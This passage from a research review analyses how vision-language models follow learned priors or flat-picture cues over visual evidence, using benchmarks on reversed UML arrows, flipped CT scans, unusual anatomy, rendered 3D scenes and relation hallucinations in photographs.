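These three-class drops are measured against the two-class prior-conforming diagrams, so they combine the effect of reversal with the effect of an extra box and line, and are not strictly conflict gaps. Crowding can't fully explain them. The mixed and fully reversed sets both have three boxes, but at the original image size, Qwen3-VL-32B answered 89.38% of dependency questions correctly in the mixed set and 41.23% in the fully reversed set.

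### Differences between relations

For the open models, the gap was about 51 points for both inheritance and aggregation. In the detailed results, it was roughly 24 points for composition and 8 for dependency.

The small gap for dependency is misleading because two of the InternVL3.5 models got almost no dependency questions right in either version of the diagram. A model that scores 1% on ordinary diagrams can't lose more than one point when the arrow changes. Qwen3-VL-32B gives a clearer comparison because it could read all four marks. The table shows its percentage accuracy at the original image size.

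| Relation | Prior-free | Prior-conforming | One arrow reversed | Conflict gap | Three classes, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | 98.64 | 99.48 | 49.65 | 49.83 | 6.17 |
| Aggregation | 99.11 | 99.83 | 83.67 | 16.16 | 20.08 |
| Dependency | 98.95 | 99.23 | 91.46 | 7.77 | 41.23 |
| Composition | 99.46 | 99.50 | 96.58 | 2.92 | 42.33 |

This model read inheritance arrows almost perfectly when the boxes contained initials, but it was right half the time when they contained familiar names and the arrow was reversed. Cheng and colleagues find that accuracy after reversal is mostly lower where the prior is stronger, which fits the inheritance result.

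The gap is more than five times as large for aggregation as for composition, even though their questions have identical wording and their marks differ only in whether the diamond is hollow or filled. A filled diamond may be easier to detect. The two sets also use different class names, so some of the difference may come from the strength of the prior.

### Larger images

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the models missed the arrows because they were too small by enlarging the diagrams to one and a half times and then twice their original width and height. The open models' gap was 32.98 points at the original size, 34.11 at the middle size and 33.34 at the largest. Accuracy rose by only one or two points on both kinds of diagram. They conclude that perception is not the bottleneck.

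That conclusion doesn't fit GPT-5.4 Mini. Its gap was 19.6 points at the original size and averaged about 5 at the two larger sizes. It also read prior-free diagrams more accurately, with accuracy on composition rising from 83.11% at the original size to 99.73% at the middle size. GPT-5.4 improved similarly on the harder diagrams. Its accuracy on reversed inheritance with three classes rose from 70.26% with the smallest images to 93.04% with the largest.

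So for these two models, at least part of the error depends on how well they can see the mark. When the arrow is hard to make out, the prior has more influence on the answer. Enlarging the image first is an easy precaution for anyone who uses a commercial model to check a diagram, but it may not be enough, since GPT-5.4 had difficulty with enlarged composition diagrams.

### Models that can't read arrows at all

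Cheng and colleagues use the prior-free diagrams to check that a model can interpret the notation. They treat a low score on reversed diagrams as evidence of bias only if, on the prior-free diagrams, the model lists the class names exactly in at least 95% of cases and answers at least 50% of the relation questions correctly.

The table gives average accuracy over the four relations, with the prior-free column rounded.

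| Model | Prior-free | One arrow reversed |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 20 | 39.06 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 12 | 1.66 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 49 | 15.00 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 52 | 18.79 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 1 | 21.74 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 68 | 32.23 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98 | 76.14 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 99 | 80.29 |

The InternVL3.5 results can't show a trend in bias with model size, because only the 38B model meets both conditions. The 2B model scores higher than the 38B model in the last column, but this isn't evidence that larger models have learned stronger priors or that the 2B model pays more attention to the picture. The 2B model fails both conditions, and with initials it often couldn't even list the labels. The 4B model could answer only 12% of the questions when there was no prior to mislead it, so its 1.66% on reversed diagrams is almost no evidence about bias.

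Qwen3-VL improves with size on two-class diagrams, and the 4B, 8B and 32B models all meet the conditions. The improvement doesn't hold for three reversed classes, where the 8B model scored 44.01% and the 32B model 32.24%.

The four open models that meet both conditions have a mean gap of 32.94 points, almost the same as the gap for all eight. Cheng and colleagues take this as support for their main result. But the 50% condition applies to an average over four relations, so a model can pass while failing almost completely on some of them. InternVL3.5-38B passes because it reads diamonds very well. At the original image size, it scored 99.41% on prior-free aggregation and 96.78% on composition, but 9.00% on dependency and 4.07% on inheritance. Its near-zero score on reversed inheritance is therefore no more informative than the smaller models' results. Qwen3-VL-4B has the same problem with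 dependency, where it scored 17.72%.

Only Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B could read all four marks. Their gaps at the original size were 22.2 and 19.2 points. These gaps are a better estimate than 33 points of how much familiar names and a reversed arrow lower the score of an open model that can read the notation, although they come from two models in one family.

The initials are an imperfect control for the smallest models. Replacing "GoldenRetriever" with "GR" removes the prior, but it also makes the label harder for a small model to read. InternVL3.5-2B listed the full class names correctly in about 99% of composition diagrams, but the initials in only 14% to 17%.

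### Other explanations for the gap

Cheng and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that models rely more on their knowledge of the classes than on the diagram. Three features of the study's design could also explain part of the gap.

The scoring program counts Unknown as wrong, along with any output it can't interpret. The open models got about 31% of the prior-conforming diagrams wrong. Following the prior gives the right answer on these diagrams, so the errors must have another cause. Errors that are equally common in both versions cancel out when one accuracy is subtracted from the other. But a model might answer Unknown more often when the arrow contradicts the names, because the direction seems unclear. This cautious answer would still widen the gap. The 33.48-point gap is therefore not the rate of prior-following errors. To measure that rate, researchers need to count such errors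 separately from other wrong answers, as *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) does for altered images.

**A model may tend to answer yes.** *VaPR* (2025) found this tendency in LLaVA-v1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, which favoured "yes" even when "no" was correct. Suppose every question in the UML benchmark is about the usual direction, as in the elephant example. The right answer is then True for every prior-conforming diagram and False for every reversed one. A model that reads a share r of the arrows and answers True for the rest scores 100% on the prior-conforming set and r on the reversed set, just like the imaginary model that fell back on its prior. If half the questions in each set are about the opposite direction, the model that favours yes scores r + (1 − r)/2 on both sets, so there is no gap between its scores.

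The balance between True and False answers therefore matters a great deal. The paper's appendix gives item counts by condition and relation, but not by correct answer. However, Cheng and colleagues describe 50% as the score of a model that always answers True on the prior-free diagrams, which implies that True is correct for half of those questions.

If that is right, a habit of answering True can't explain Qwen3-VL-32B's results. The model got 49.65% of the reversed inheritance questions right. If it had read only that share of the arrows and answered True to the rest, it would have scored about 75% on balanced prior-free questions (49.65 + 50.35/2 = 74.8), but it scored 98.64%. It might answer True more readily when it recognizes the names, but that would be an effect of the prior.

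The same clue helps explain the very low scores. InternVL3.5-4B got none of the prior-free dependency questions right. On balanced questions, always answering True or always answering False would score about 50%, so this model must have answered Unknown or read the arrows backwards.

To avoid depending on such a clue, an experimenter could ask about both directions for every diagram ("Does Elephant inherit from Mammal?" and "Does Mammal inherit from Elephant?") and give credit only when both answers are right. A model that always says yes, or always says no, would then score zero. Another option is to score the True and False questions separately. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), a study of text models, uses the lower of the two scores, because the average can look good even when one is very high and the other very low.

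**The layout may favour the old answer.** *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o transcribed small diagrams by inferring links from the top-to-bottom order of the boxes or the meaning of their labels, and struggled when neither helped. Cheng and colleagues keep the boxes in place when they reverse an arrow, so the layout could still suggest the original direction and add to the gap. The prior-free diagrams rule this out only if some of their arrows also run against the usual arrangement.

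A reversed arrow may also be harder to read simply because it points in a less familiar direction. On a set of difficult cases from software architecture diagrams, *Benchmarking and Evaluating VLMs for Software Architecture Diagram Understanding* (2026) found that no model got more than 40% correct when the arrows didn't point to the right.

I expect layout and arrow direction to affect aggregation and composition about equally, so they are poor explanations for the difference between the two.

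### Whether relations are special

Models make similar errors about how many parts a thing has. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) introduces 554 pairs of photorealistic images. One image in each pair shows a familiar subject with its usual number of parts, and the other shows a different number, such as a parrot with four legs or a car with six wheels. Most of the counts are small so that the task tests reliance on the prior more than counting ability.

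Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The human figures come from majority votes among 25 screened participants, so they hide individual mistakes, but they show that the altered images are clear enough to count.

Each question had four options: the altered number, the usual number and two others. The usual number made up 77% of the models' errors, compared with the third or so expected if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. The UML results lack this breakdown. The multiple-choice format also removes any effect of a habit of answering yes, which is why Alzahrani and colleagues left out yes/no questions.

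Counting difficulty still accounts for some of the loss. Accuracy on altered images was 69% when the correct count was two and 20% when it was seven or more. Vo and colleagues had earlier reported an average accuracy of 17.05% on altered images, but Alzahrani and colleagues point out that some of those images required high counts, which are hard even without a misleading prior.

Models gave the usual number of parts for 64% to 67% of images with parts removed, compared with 22% to 36% of images with parts added. Unlike an extra leg, a missing leg leaves only a gap to detect, as a deleted arrow does.

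The prior seems to come from different sources in the two benchmarks. In CounterCount, replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so recognizing the parrot in the picture must be enough to trigger the usual count. A class diagram has no familiar object to recognize, and the prior comes from the names. Warning the models that some images were altered and telling them to count only what they saw raised counting accuracy by just 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8 points.

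CounterCount contains no relations, and its models and question format differ from those of the UML benchmark, so the sizes of their gaps aren't comparable. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CDH-Bench*, provide a fairer comparison, with 100 pairs of images each for relations, counts and attributes such as colour. Their relations include a mouse hunting a cat and a whale in a fish tank. Averaging their results over eight models gives these conflict gaps, in points:

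| What the altered image changes | Yes/no questions | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | 19.7 | 21.9 |
| Count | 15.3 | 26.4 |
| Attribute | 14.2 | 28.8 |

Relations have the largest gap in one format and the smallest in the other. Averaged over both formats, all three gaps are about 21 points, so there is little sign that relations are unusually vulnerable. A tendency to answer yes would widen the gap in the yes/no column, because those questions ask whether the usual state holds, such as whether a chicken has two wings and not six. But the gap for relations is just as large with four options, where that tendency can't affect the answers. *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* (Chen, Hu and Luo, 2026), a follow-up, found that wrong answers tended to match the option the model preferred without the image, most clearly for counts and relations.

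Relations are easier to test in diagrams than in photographs. Reversing a UML arrow takes one small change to the diagram's source text, whereas image generators have trouble drawing unusual relations. Wang and colleagues accepted only 38.5% of their generated images with altered spatial relations, compared with 88.9% of those with altered colours, although they rejected some images for poor quality or ambiguity.

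Results from diagrams can't substitute for results from photographs. GPT-5.4 had almost no gap on two-class UML diagrams, but on Chen and colleagues' images of unusual relations it lost 35 points with yes/no questions and 26 with four options.

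## Relative position in scans and rendered scenes

Turning or mirroring an image changes a relation like "left of", even though the image contains no mark for that relation that could be deleted or reversed. If the liver is to the left of the stomach, mirroring the image puts it to the right but doesn't change what a model has learned about the two organs.

In *Your other Left!*, Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025) built a test on this idea using abdominal CT scans. A CT scanner takes X-ray cross-sections of the body, and an axial slice is a horizontal cross-section of a person standing upright. Nearly everyone's organs are in the same places, so a model can learn a strong prior about their positions.

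### Turned and mirrored scans

The benchmark, MIRP (Medical Imaging Relative Positioning), has 4,878 slices from two public collections. A program called TotalSegmentator outlined the organs, bones, muscles and vessels in each slice. Wolf and colleagues rotated and flipped the slices at random, picked two structures at least 50 pixels apart, and asked a yes/no question such as "Is the left kidney below the stomach?" The centres of the two outlines determined the correct answer, which was yes for half of the questions. In the prompt, the researchers told the models to answer from the image and not from knowledge of anatomy.

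The four models were GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and three smaller downloadable models: Pixtral 12B, Llama 3.2 11B and Janus Pro 7B. All four scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

A model could score 50% by guessing or by always giving the usual anatomical answer, which is right only when the turned slice happens to match it. To distinguish these strategies, Wolf and colleagues scored the answers to the left/right questions twice, once against the image and once against standard anatomy. They left out "above" and "below" because "above" in a body could mean nearer the head or nearer the front.

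| Model | Agreement with the image | Agreement with standard anatomy | Implied conflict gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 75.7% | 51 points |
| Pixtral | 50.8% | 57.4% | 15 points |
| Llama 3.2 | 49.1% | 54.7% | 9 points |
| Janus Pro | 49.0% | 49.3% | −1 point |

The last column is a calculation from the other two. Random flips should make the image and standard anatomy give the same answer to about half of the questions. Let c be a model's accuracy on that half and x its accuracy on the half where they conflict. If every reply is a valid yes or no, then

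agreement with the image = (c + x)/2

agreement with anatomy = (c + 1 − x)/2

This gives GPT-4o a score of 76% on slices that match the prior (c) and 25% on slices that contradict it (x). Its 50.6% is the average of the two. A reviewer of Wolf and colleagues' paper had asked for this comparison.

The results for individual rotations don't fully fit this explanation. GPT-4o and Pixtral did better than chance on the two combinations of flip and rotation that put the patient's left on the left of the image, and Wolf and colleagues describe all the other combinations as at chance. A model that follows anatomy should do worse than chance when the patient's left is on the right of the image. However, these results include the above/below questions, which would dilute the effect, and the paper doesn't report scores for the two types of question separately.

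### Hiding the names

GPT-4o may have given the textbook answer because it couldn't find the pancreas in a grey slice, so agreement with anatomy doesn't show that it could have read the positions from the scan. Two further steps address this possibility.

Wolf and colleagues put a number, a letter or a coloured dot on each structure and mentioned the markers in the question, as in "Is the left kidney (A) below the stomach (B)?" A model no longer has to recognize either organ, because it can compare the positions of A and B. GPT-4o still scored only 59.7% with letters, its best type of marker, and Pixtral scored 55.2% with dots.

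They then kept the markers but removed the names from the question, asking "Is the letter A below the letter B?" GPT-4o's accuracy rose to over 85%, and Pixtral's to 76.2%.

The question that named the organs already contained everything needed to answer correctly, so mentioning them lowered GPT-4o's score by at least 25 points. This drop and the agreement with anatomy suggest that GPT-4o relies on a prior about where organs usually are. It can compare two positions in a turned slice, but it often fails to do so when the question names organs, and its left/right answers then tend to match the prior. GPT-4o did well on the same turned slices without the names, which also answers another reviewer's concern that scans in the wrong orientation might simply confuse the models.

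The organs were still visible around the markers, so their names seem to matter more here than their appearance. Alzahrani and colleagues found the reverse with altered animals, perhaps because models recognize a parrot more easily than a spleen in cross-section.

The same claim fails for Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro. Janus Pro's answers matched anatomy no more often than chance, and Llama 3.2's only slightly more often. Hiding the names raised Janus Pro's score from 50.6% to 67.0%, so the names somehow made the question harder for it. But Wolf and colleagues tested the models on plain white images with two markers in random places, and Janus Pro scored only 68.3% with its best type of marker, compared with 87.0% for Pixtral. Llama 3.2 did even worse. These models generally struggle with relative position, so anatomy isn't needed to explain their errors on scans.

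A third reviewer recommended rejecting the paper, partly because it never tested whether the models knew any anatomy. GPT-4o's 75.7% is reasonable evidence that it knew some, because it couldn't have got the anatomical answer from a randomly flipped slice. The objection holds for Janus Pro, which may have no anatomical prior to follow. The paper could have settled this by asking the models the same questions without the scans.

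### Whose left?

Radiologists view an axial slice as if looking up from the feet of a patient lying face up, so the patient's right is on the left of the image. The liver, which is on the patient's right, therefore appears on the left of an ordinary slice. The answer to "Is the liver to the right of the stomach?" is yes if "right" means the patient's right, but no if it means the right of the image.

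This makes left/right questions about scans different from questions about class diagrams. A model that follows its prior gives the wrong answer about the image even when the scan is ordinary. A model that has also learned the viewing convention could answer correctly without using the image, by swapping left and right. Wolf and colleagues added random flips for this reason.

The convention also allows another possible explanation of GPT-4o's answers, that it took "left" to mean the patient's left and answered for a typical patient. Replacing the names with letters removes this ambiguity as well as the prior, because "left" then refers to the image. The instruction to go by the image should have ruled out the patient's left, but adding "Ignore anatomical correctness" to the prompt brought no measurable improvement. Separate results for above and below would help distinguish the two explanations,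 because the convention doesn't swap those directions, but the paper reports the marker results for all four directions together.

Some newer models get the convention wrong. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) asked models to draw boxes around organs such as the left kidney. GPT-5.1 and GLM-4V-Plus put the box in the wrong half of the image about three quarters of the time. Random guessing would be wrong about half the time, so these two models were probably applying the wrong convention. GPT-5.5 never chose the wrong side, but on ordinary scans it could have worked out the side from anatomy and the convention, without using the image.

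Reminding a model of the convention can help. In *MedGround* (2026), a VLM checked whether descriptions of chest X-rays matched the images, and it wrongly rejected some that mentioned left or right. With a reminder in the prompt, the share it accepted rose from 88.95% to 97.22%.

### Patients with unusual anatomy

In situs inversus, the internal organs are a mirror image of the usual layout. The condition affects about one person in 10,000, according to *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025). Surgery and tumours can also move organs. A surgeon needs to know about such differences, but a model that follows its prior will report the usual arrangement.

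MIRP's flips make an ordinary patient's scan look much like a correctly displayed scan of someone with situs inversus, but they also produce images that no hospital would display. Mayer and colleagues avoided such images by collecting real cases. Their benchmark has 100 medical images of unusual anatomy and 100 of usual anatomy, and it uses the same 34 questions for both.

The 25 models averaged 71% accuracy on usual anatomy and 28% on unusual anatomy. GPT-5, the most accurate model on the unusual images, fell from 79.9% to 43.9%, while three medical students fell from 91.2% to 83.0%. GPT-5 gave the answer for usual anatomy on 49.1% of the unusual images, nearly nine in ten of its errors there. The students gave that answer on 11.7% of them.

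This is strong evidence that anatomical priors affect newer models, but weaker evidence about position, because many of the questions ask for a count, such as the number of fingers or kidneys. The clearest question about position asks which side of the patient's body the tip of the heart is on, and only four of the unusual images test it. Most models answered "left" for a patient whose heart pointed right.

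Larger models were hardly better. Qwen3-VL scored 25.0% on unusual anatomy with 2 billion parameters and 25.9% with 235 billion. Mentioning that the image might show a rare case raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points for seven of the eight models tested this way and lowered it by 6 points for the eighth. Worked examples in the prompt didn't close the gap either. When allowed to answer "Unsure", the models did so for only 2.5% of the unusual images.

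Mayer and colleagues also reversed the experiment by giving models a false expectation of unusual anatomy, and the models then failed on the ordinary images. A prior can therefore come from the prompt as well as from training. In a hospital, a mistaken note in a patient's history might have the same effect.

### Errors that a prior doesn't explain

A low score on a medical position test isn't always due to a lack of anatomical knowledge. Abel, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2026) asked two other models 938 of MIRP's questions in *A Modular Agent for Reliable and Auditable Spatial Relation Verification in CT*. Qwen2-VL 7B scored 51.6%, and MedGemma 4B, which Google trained for medical use, scored 51.8%. A system that located both organs with a separate detector and compared their coordinates scored 94.1%, so the slices contain the information needed to answer most of the questions.

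MedGemma probably failed because it answered yes to nearly every question, which requires no knowledge of anatomy. Its F1 score, which combines the share of true "yes" cases that a model finds with the share of its "yes" answers that are right, was 67.2. A model that always says yes would get 66.7 on a balanced test.

Some errors come from how the images are supplied. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026), GPT-5.4 sometimes switched the side on which it reported a brain lesion when given the images in reverse order. This happened in up to 20.5% of cases with T2 images, a type of MRI scan. Reversing the order changes neither the lesion's side in each image nor what is anatomically usual.

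The vision encoder may also fail to represent left and right in a usable form. *ORGANIC-3D* (Liu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested encoders that score how well a sentence matches a CT scan, comparing the scores for a correct sentence and the same sentence with "left" and "right" swapped. On chest scans, the existing public encoders scored the correct sentence higher at most 66% of the time, with 50% expected by chance. COLIPRI, one of the best at detecting abnormalities, did so only 51.0% of the time. The language model's priors can't be responsible, because these encoders don't generate answers.

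Two other recent benchmarks have many more questions but can't separate these causes. Monon, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Volume*, found that eight models built for three-dimensional scans averaged 34% on questions about location. Trinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Medical Diagnostics*, found that GPT-5.4 averaged 39.2% on multiple-choice questions where guessing would give 25%. They discarded questions that at least two of three language models could answer without the scan, so general knowledge should help less than usual. But a wrong answer on the remaining questions could still come from a misleading prior or poor vision. Neither study turned the scans or hid the names.

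None of these newer studies repeats MIRP's name-hiding step with a commercial model from 2026, so the most direct evidence that organ names override readable positions still comes from GPT-4o and, less strongly, Pixtral.

### When the flat picture misleads

In CueClash, the November 2026 benchmark by Dan, the misleading influence is the picture itself rather than something outside it, as in MIRP. Each rendered scene contains four to eight coloured cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones on a grey floor. Their sizes don't depend on their shapes, so a model has no usual size to recall. Without the image, no model did better than chance.

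The cube described earlier covers 132 pixels in the image, and the gap covers 60. On the floor of the scene, the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85 units wide, so the cube fits with 0.73 units to spare.

One unit of width covers about 118 pixels at the cube (132/1.12) but only about 32 at the gap (60/1.85). Part of this difference is because the gap is farther from the camera. The rest is because the objects on either side of the gap are at different depths, so the gap runs partly away from the camera and looks narrower than it is. A model has to allow for both effects to answer correctly.

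CueClash tests five relations: closer, taller, touching, between and fits. For each one, Dan identified a cue in the flat picture that a model might use, such as comparing pixel widths for "fits". The statements are balanced so that the cue gives the right answer for exactly half of them. The shortcut gap is

accuracy when the cue is right − accuracy when the cue is wrong

This measure is the conflict gap with a visual cue in place of a prior. A model that used only the cue would score 100% on the half where the cue is right and 0% on the half where it is wrong, for a gap of 100 points and an overall accuracy of 50%. At medium difficulty, GPT-5.5 scored 96.0% when the cue was right and 61.0% when it was wrong, a gap of 35 points.

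The table shows the gaps at low reasoning effort. The second and third columns give the range over three difficulty levels, and the other two are for the medium level.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap, all relations | Gap without "between" and "touching" | Gap for "fits" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.7% | +18 to +21 | +7 to +12 | +32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.5% | +29 to +37 | +27 to +29 | +65 |
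| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 81.7% | +24 to +25 | +17 to +22 | +45 |

The overall range of +18 to +37 points probably overstates the effect of the cues. For "touching", whenever two objects touch but look separate, a third object hides the point of contact. For "between", the false statements with a misleading cue are also the ones closest to being true. Both kinds of cases would be hard for these other reasons, so the range of +7 to +29 points, which excludes the two relations, is a safer estimate.

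The effect is clearest for "fits". After adjusting for clutter, hidden objects and other sources of difficulty, the gaps on the medium level were still 24 points for Opus 5.5, 56 for GPT-5.5 and 29 for Gemini. The models didn't all make the same mistake. When an object looked too wide but would fit, as in the cube example, Opus 5.5 was right 53% of the time and GPT-5.5 20%. When an object looked narrow enough but was too wide, Opus 5.5 was right 83% of the time and GPT-5.5 47%. The second case mainly requires allowing for distance, which Opus 5.5 usually did. In the first case, the gap is usually slanted too, and a simple program that corrected for distance but not slant got only 3% of these cases right.

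High reasoning effort reduced the gap for "fits" by 15 to 22 points. Opus 5.5's gap fell from 32 to 10 points, while Gemini's change could have been due to chance. GPT-5.5's accuracy on "fits" when the cue was wrong rose from 33% to 57%. Across all five relations, the gap shrank by only 5 to 10 points.

The models had difficulty getting the layout from the picture, not with the relations themselves. When Dan replaced the image with the objects' floor coordinates and gave an exact definition of each relation, all three models answered 99% to 100% of the questions correctly, with almost no gap. Keeping the image but adding pixel measurements and each object's distance from the camera reduced the gaps for "fits" to between 10 and 20 points.

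Five weaker models scored below 70% even with the coordinates, and Dan doesn't interpret their gaps. The white images in MIRP and the prior-free class diagrams serve the same purpose.

The models also drew overhead maps of the scenes. They mostly got the depth order of the objects right but placed near and far objects too close together. GPT-5.5's medium-level maps were about as compressed as if it had copied positions straight from the picture. Opus 5.5 corrected about 60% of the compression, similar to what people do when they judge real scenes. But the errors in a model's maps were only weakly related to its wrong answers about "fits", so the compression may not have caused those answers.

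Relying on these cues usually works. In randomly arranged scenes, the cues for all the relations except "closer" gave the right answer for 82% to 99% of statements. On a set of 600 photographs, the three models correctly chose the nearer of two objects 95% to 98% of the time. The 88 photographs in which the lower object was farther away accounted for 60% to 82% of the models' errors.

### Telling a prior from a visual cue

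A prior and a visual cue can produce the same gap in accuracy but, as with the class diagrams, the errors they cause have different remedies. Most of GPT-4o's errors disappeared when the names were removed. An error caused by the flat picture should disappear when the model gets the same scene in another form. In CueClash, an overhead map of the scene reduced the gap to 4 or 5 points for all three models. A second camera view was less reliable and left GPT-5.5 with a gap of 30 points.

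A score well below chance can show that a model is using the picture. If half of the correct answers are yes and half are no, a model that ignores the picture should score about 50%, whichever answer it favors. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) reports that three models scored below chance on questions about depth. When the image was blank, they favored one answer only mildly, too little to explain the result, so they must have been getting depth information from the picture and using it backwards. By contrast, a model relying on a prior should score near 50% on MIRP's randomly flipped slices, as GPT-4o did.

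Hiding the names separates the two causes only if the new question still tests the same relation. "Is A left of B?" depends only on where the markers are in the image, so a model that can compare two positions should get it right. But if the question is whether A is behind B, the markers leave every misleading depth cue in place. A model that still gets it wrong may be following one of those cues or may be unable to judge depth at all. The experimenter would have to supply the layout to find out which.

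## Invented relations in photographs

In the experiments described so far, researchers drew, turned or altered the pictures, or chose them for what they showed, so they knew which answer a prior would favour. With an ordinary photograph, they first have to establish which relations it shows. They can then count the relations a model invents by asking yes/no questions about particular relations, or by letting the model describe the picture freely and checking each relation it mentions.

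### Yes/no questions

The yes/no method comes from POPE, a test of whether models report objects that aren't there. POPE's "adversarial" questions are about absent objects that usually appear with something in the picture, such as a refrigerator in a kitchen scene (*Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, 2026).

Wu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, applied this format to relations. They built their benchmark, R-Bench, from photographs with ten captions each, in four steps:

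1. A program broke the captions down into triplets, such as (man, riding, horse).
2. They looked for triplets that shared two of the three parts in the captions of COCO, an image collection behind much of the training data for VLMs of that time. This might turn up (man, feeding, horse).
3. A language model, Llama 2, wrote yes/no questions based on the captions and the related triplets.
4. People removed faulty questions, including those with a wrong or undecidable answer. This left 11,651 of the original 24,897.

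The second step supplies false relations that sound plausible. Of the final questions, 7,883 are about the whole picture. The other 3,768 are about how two objects, marked with coloured boxes or outlines, are related.

A model that always answered yes would get 65.1% of the whole-picture questions right, so Wu, Ji and colleagues scored the models on random subsets with equal numbers of yes and no answers. LLaVA-1.5, a downloadable model from 2023, scored 71.23% overall and 96.89% on true relations. This implies a score of about 46% on false relations (2 × 71.23 − 96.89), so it accepted more than half of them. Qwen-VL did best of the four models tested, with 79.19% overall and about 73% on false relations. When coloured boxes marked the two objects, the four models scored between 52% and 59%, little better than guessing.

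These scores are now mostly of historical interest, although *Mitigating Action-Relation Hallucinations in LVLMs via Relation-aware Visual Enhancement* (2026) still uses R-Bench to test LLaVA-1.5.

All four models did 3 to 9 points better on POPE-style questions about objects than on questions about relations. Wu, Ji and colleagues conclude that models invent relations more than objects. But nobody matched the false objects and false relations for difficulty, and a model can also get a relation question wrong because it misses one of the objects.

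### Relations that usually go together

Wu, Ji and colleagues looked for the source of the errors in LLaVA-1.5 and describe three patterns of co-occurrence.

| What usually goes together | What the picture shows | LLaVA-1.5's error |
|---|---|---|
| Two relations: holding a hair dryer and drying hair | A person holding a hair dryer but not using it | It answers that she is drying her hair |
| A subject and a relation: soccer player and kicking | A cat in a soccer uniform, with a ball | It agrees that a soccer player is kicking a ball |
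| A relation and an object: riding and a bike | A person walking a bike | It has trouble telling walking a bike from riding one |

They also took one example of each pattern, such as "man swings bat", and ranked other relations by how often they occur with it. LLaVA-1.5 was more likely to invent the relations that occur with it more often. This fits with the model having learned the combinations from captions, but it's a correlation for a few examples in one model.

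The cat example is a more direct test because only the question's wording changed. LLaVA-1.5 answered correctly when the question said "cat" instead of "soccer player". The name in the question seems to have prompted the usual action, much as organ names did for GPT-4o on CT scans. But the wrong answer could also be an error about the object, since the model accepted a soccer player who isn't in the picture.

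Wu, Ji and colleagues blame a long-tailed distribution in the training data, in which a few things appear very often and most appear rarely. The 591,753 COCO captions contain about 2.1 million object words (3.6 per caption) but only 765,000 relation words (1.3 per caption). Of these captions, 97,522 have no relation word, while only 419 have no object word. Captions therefore give models less to learn from about relations than about objects, but these totals don't show whether a few relations dominate.

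Visual Genome, a large collection of photographs in which people labelled objects and their relations, provides better evidence of that. In *Neural Motifs*, Zellers, Yatskar and colleagues (2017) found that nearly half of the dataset's relation types describe activities, such as eating or carrying, but that these types make up only 8.7% of the labelled relations. "Using" and "holding" account for about a third of that share.

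Wu, Ji and colleagues also claim that models ignore the picture and rely on common sense, and Wu, Li and Ji (2026) repeat this conclusion in an extended version of the study. The original evidence is thin. It comes from about 20 images found on the web, and only about a dozen of the questions test common sense. The correct answer is always no, so a model that tends to say yes would fail even without relying on common sense. One example asks whether a one-wheeled motorcycle has two wheels, which is a question about counting. The UML and CT experiments support the claim much better.

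### Checking every relation in a description

A yes/no question can reveal an invented relation only if someone thought to ask about it. In *Unified Triplet-Level Hallucination Evaluation for Large Vision-Language Models*, Wu, Chung and colleagues (2024) let models answer in their own words and checked everything the models wrote. Their benchmark, Tri-HE, has 300 photographs and 1,226 questions. Each photograph comes with a scene graph, which lists the things in the photograph and the relations between them as triplets.

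GPT-4 first breaks the model's answer down into triplets. It then compares each one with the scene graph, without access to the photograph, and decides whether the scene graph supports it directly or by inference. The definitions distinguish three kinds of error:

- In an object hallucination, at least one of the two things isn't in the picture.
- In a relation hallucination, both things are in the picture, but the relation isn't in the scene graph.
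- In a prediction error, the things and the relation are all in the scene graph, but not in that combination.

The hallucination rate for one answer is

hallucinated triplets / all triplets in the answer

Wu, Chung and colleagues average this rate over all questions, so long and short answers count equally. They also report a version that averages within each image first.

In a hypothetical example, a photograph shows a woman pushing a bicycle in front of a café, with a dog behind her. Its scene graph contains (woman, pushing, bicycle), (bicycle, has, basket), (woman, in front of, café) and (dog, behind, woman). A model writes, "A woman rides a bicycle with a basket in front of a café. She is behind a dog, and a waiter is watching her."

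| Triplet from the caption | Verdict |
|---|---|
| (woman, riding, bicycle) | Relation hallucination |
| (bicycle, has, basket) | Supported |
| (woman, in front of, café) | Supported |
| (woman, behind, dog) | Prediction error |
| (waiter, watching, woman) | Object hallucination |

Two of the five triplets are hallucinations, so the rate is 2/5, or 40%. The rate for relations alone is 1/5, or 20%.

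By these definitions, reversing a relation isn't a hallucination, because "behind" does appear in the scene graph. A model that wrote that Elephant inherits from Mammal when the diagram shows the opposite would be making a prediction error. But GPT-4's instructions omit that category and require it to attribute every unsupported triplet to either an object or the relation. If GPT-4 attributed the error in (woman, behind, dog) to the relation, the caption's overall rate would rise to 60% and its relation rate to 40%.

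Wu, Chung and colleagues tested seven downloadable models and report that relation hallucinations are a more serious problem than object hallucinations. The difference is small, with image-level rates averaging 22.3% for relations and 21.2% for objects. Two of the models, MiniGPT-4 and Llama 3.2, made more object errors than relation errors.

These averages may understate the difference, because each triplet has two objects that could be wrong but only one relation, and a triplet with an absent object can't count as a relation hallucination. LLaVA-1.5 had an object error in 18.6% of its triplets and a relation error in 22.0%, so the relation was wrong in about 27% (22.0/81.4) of the triplets where both objects were present.

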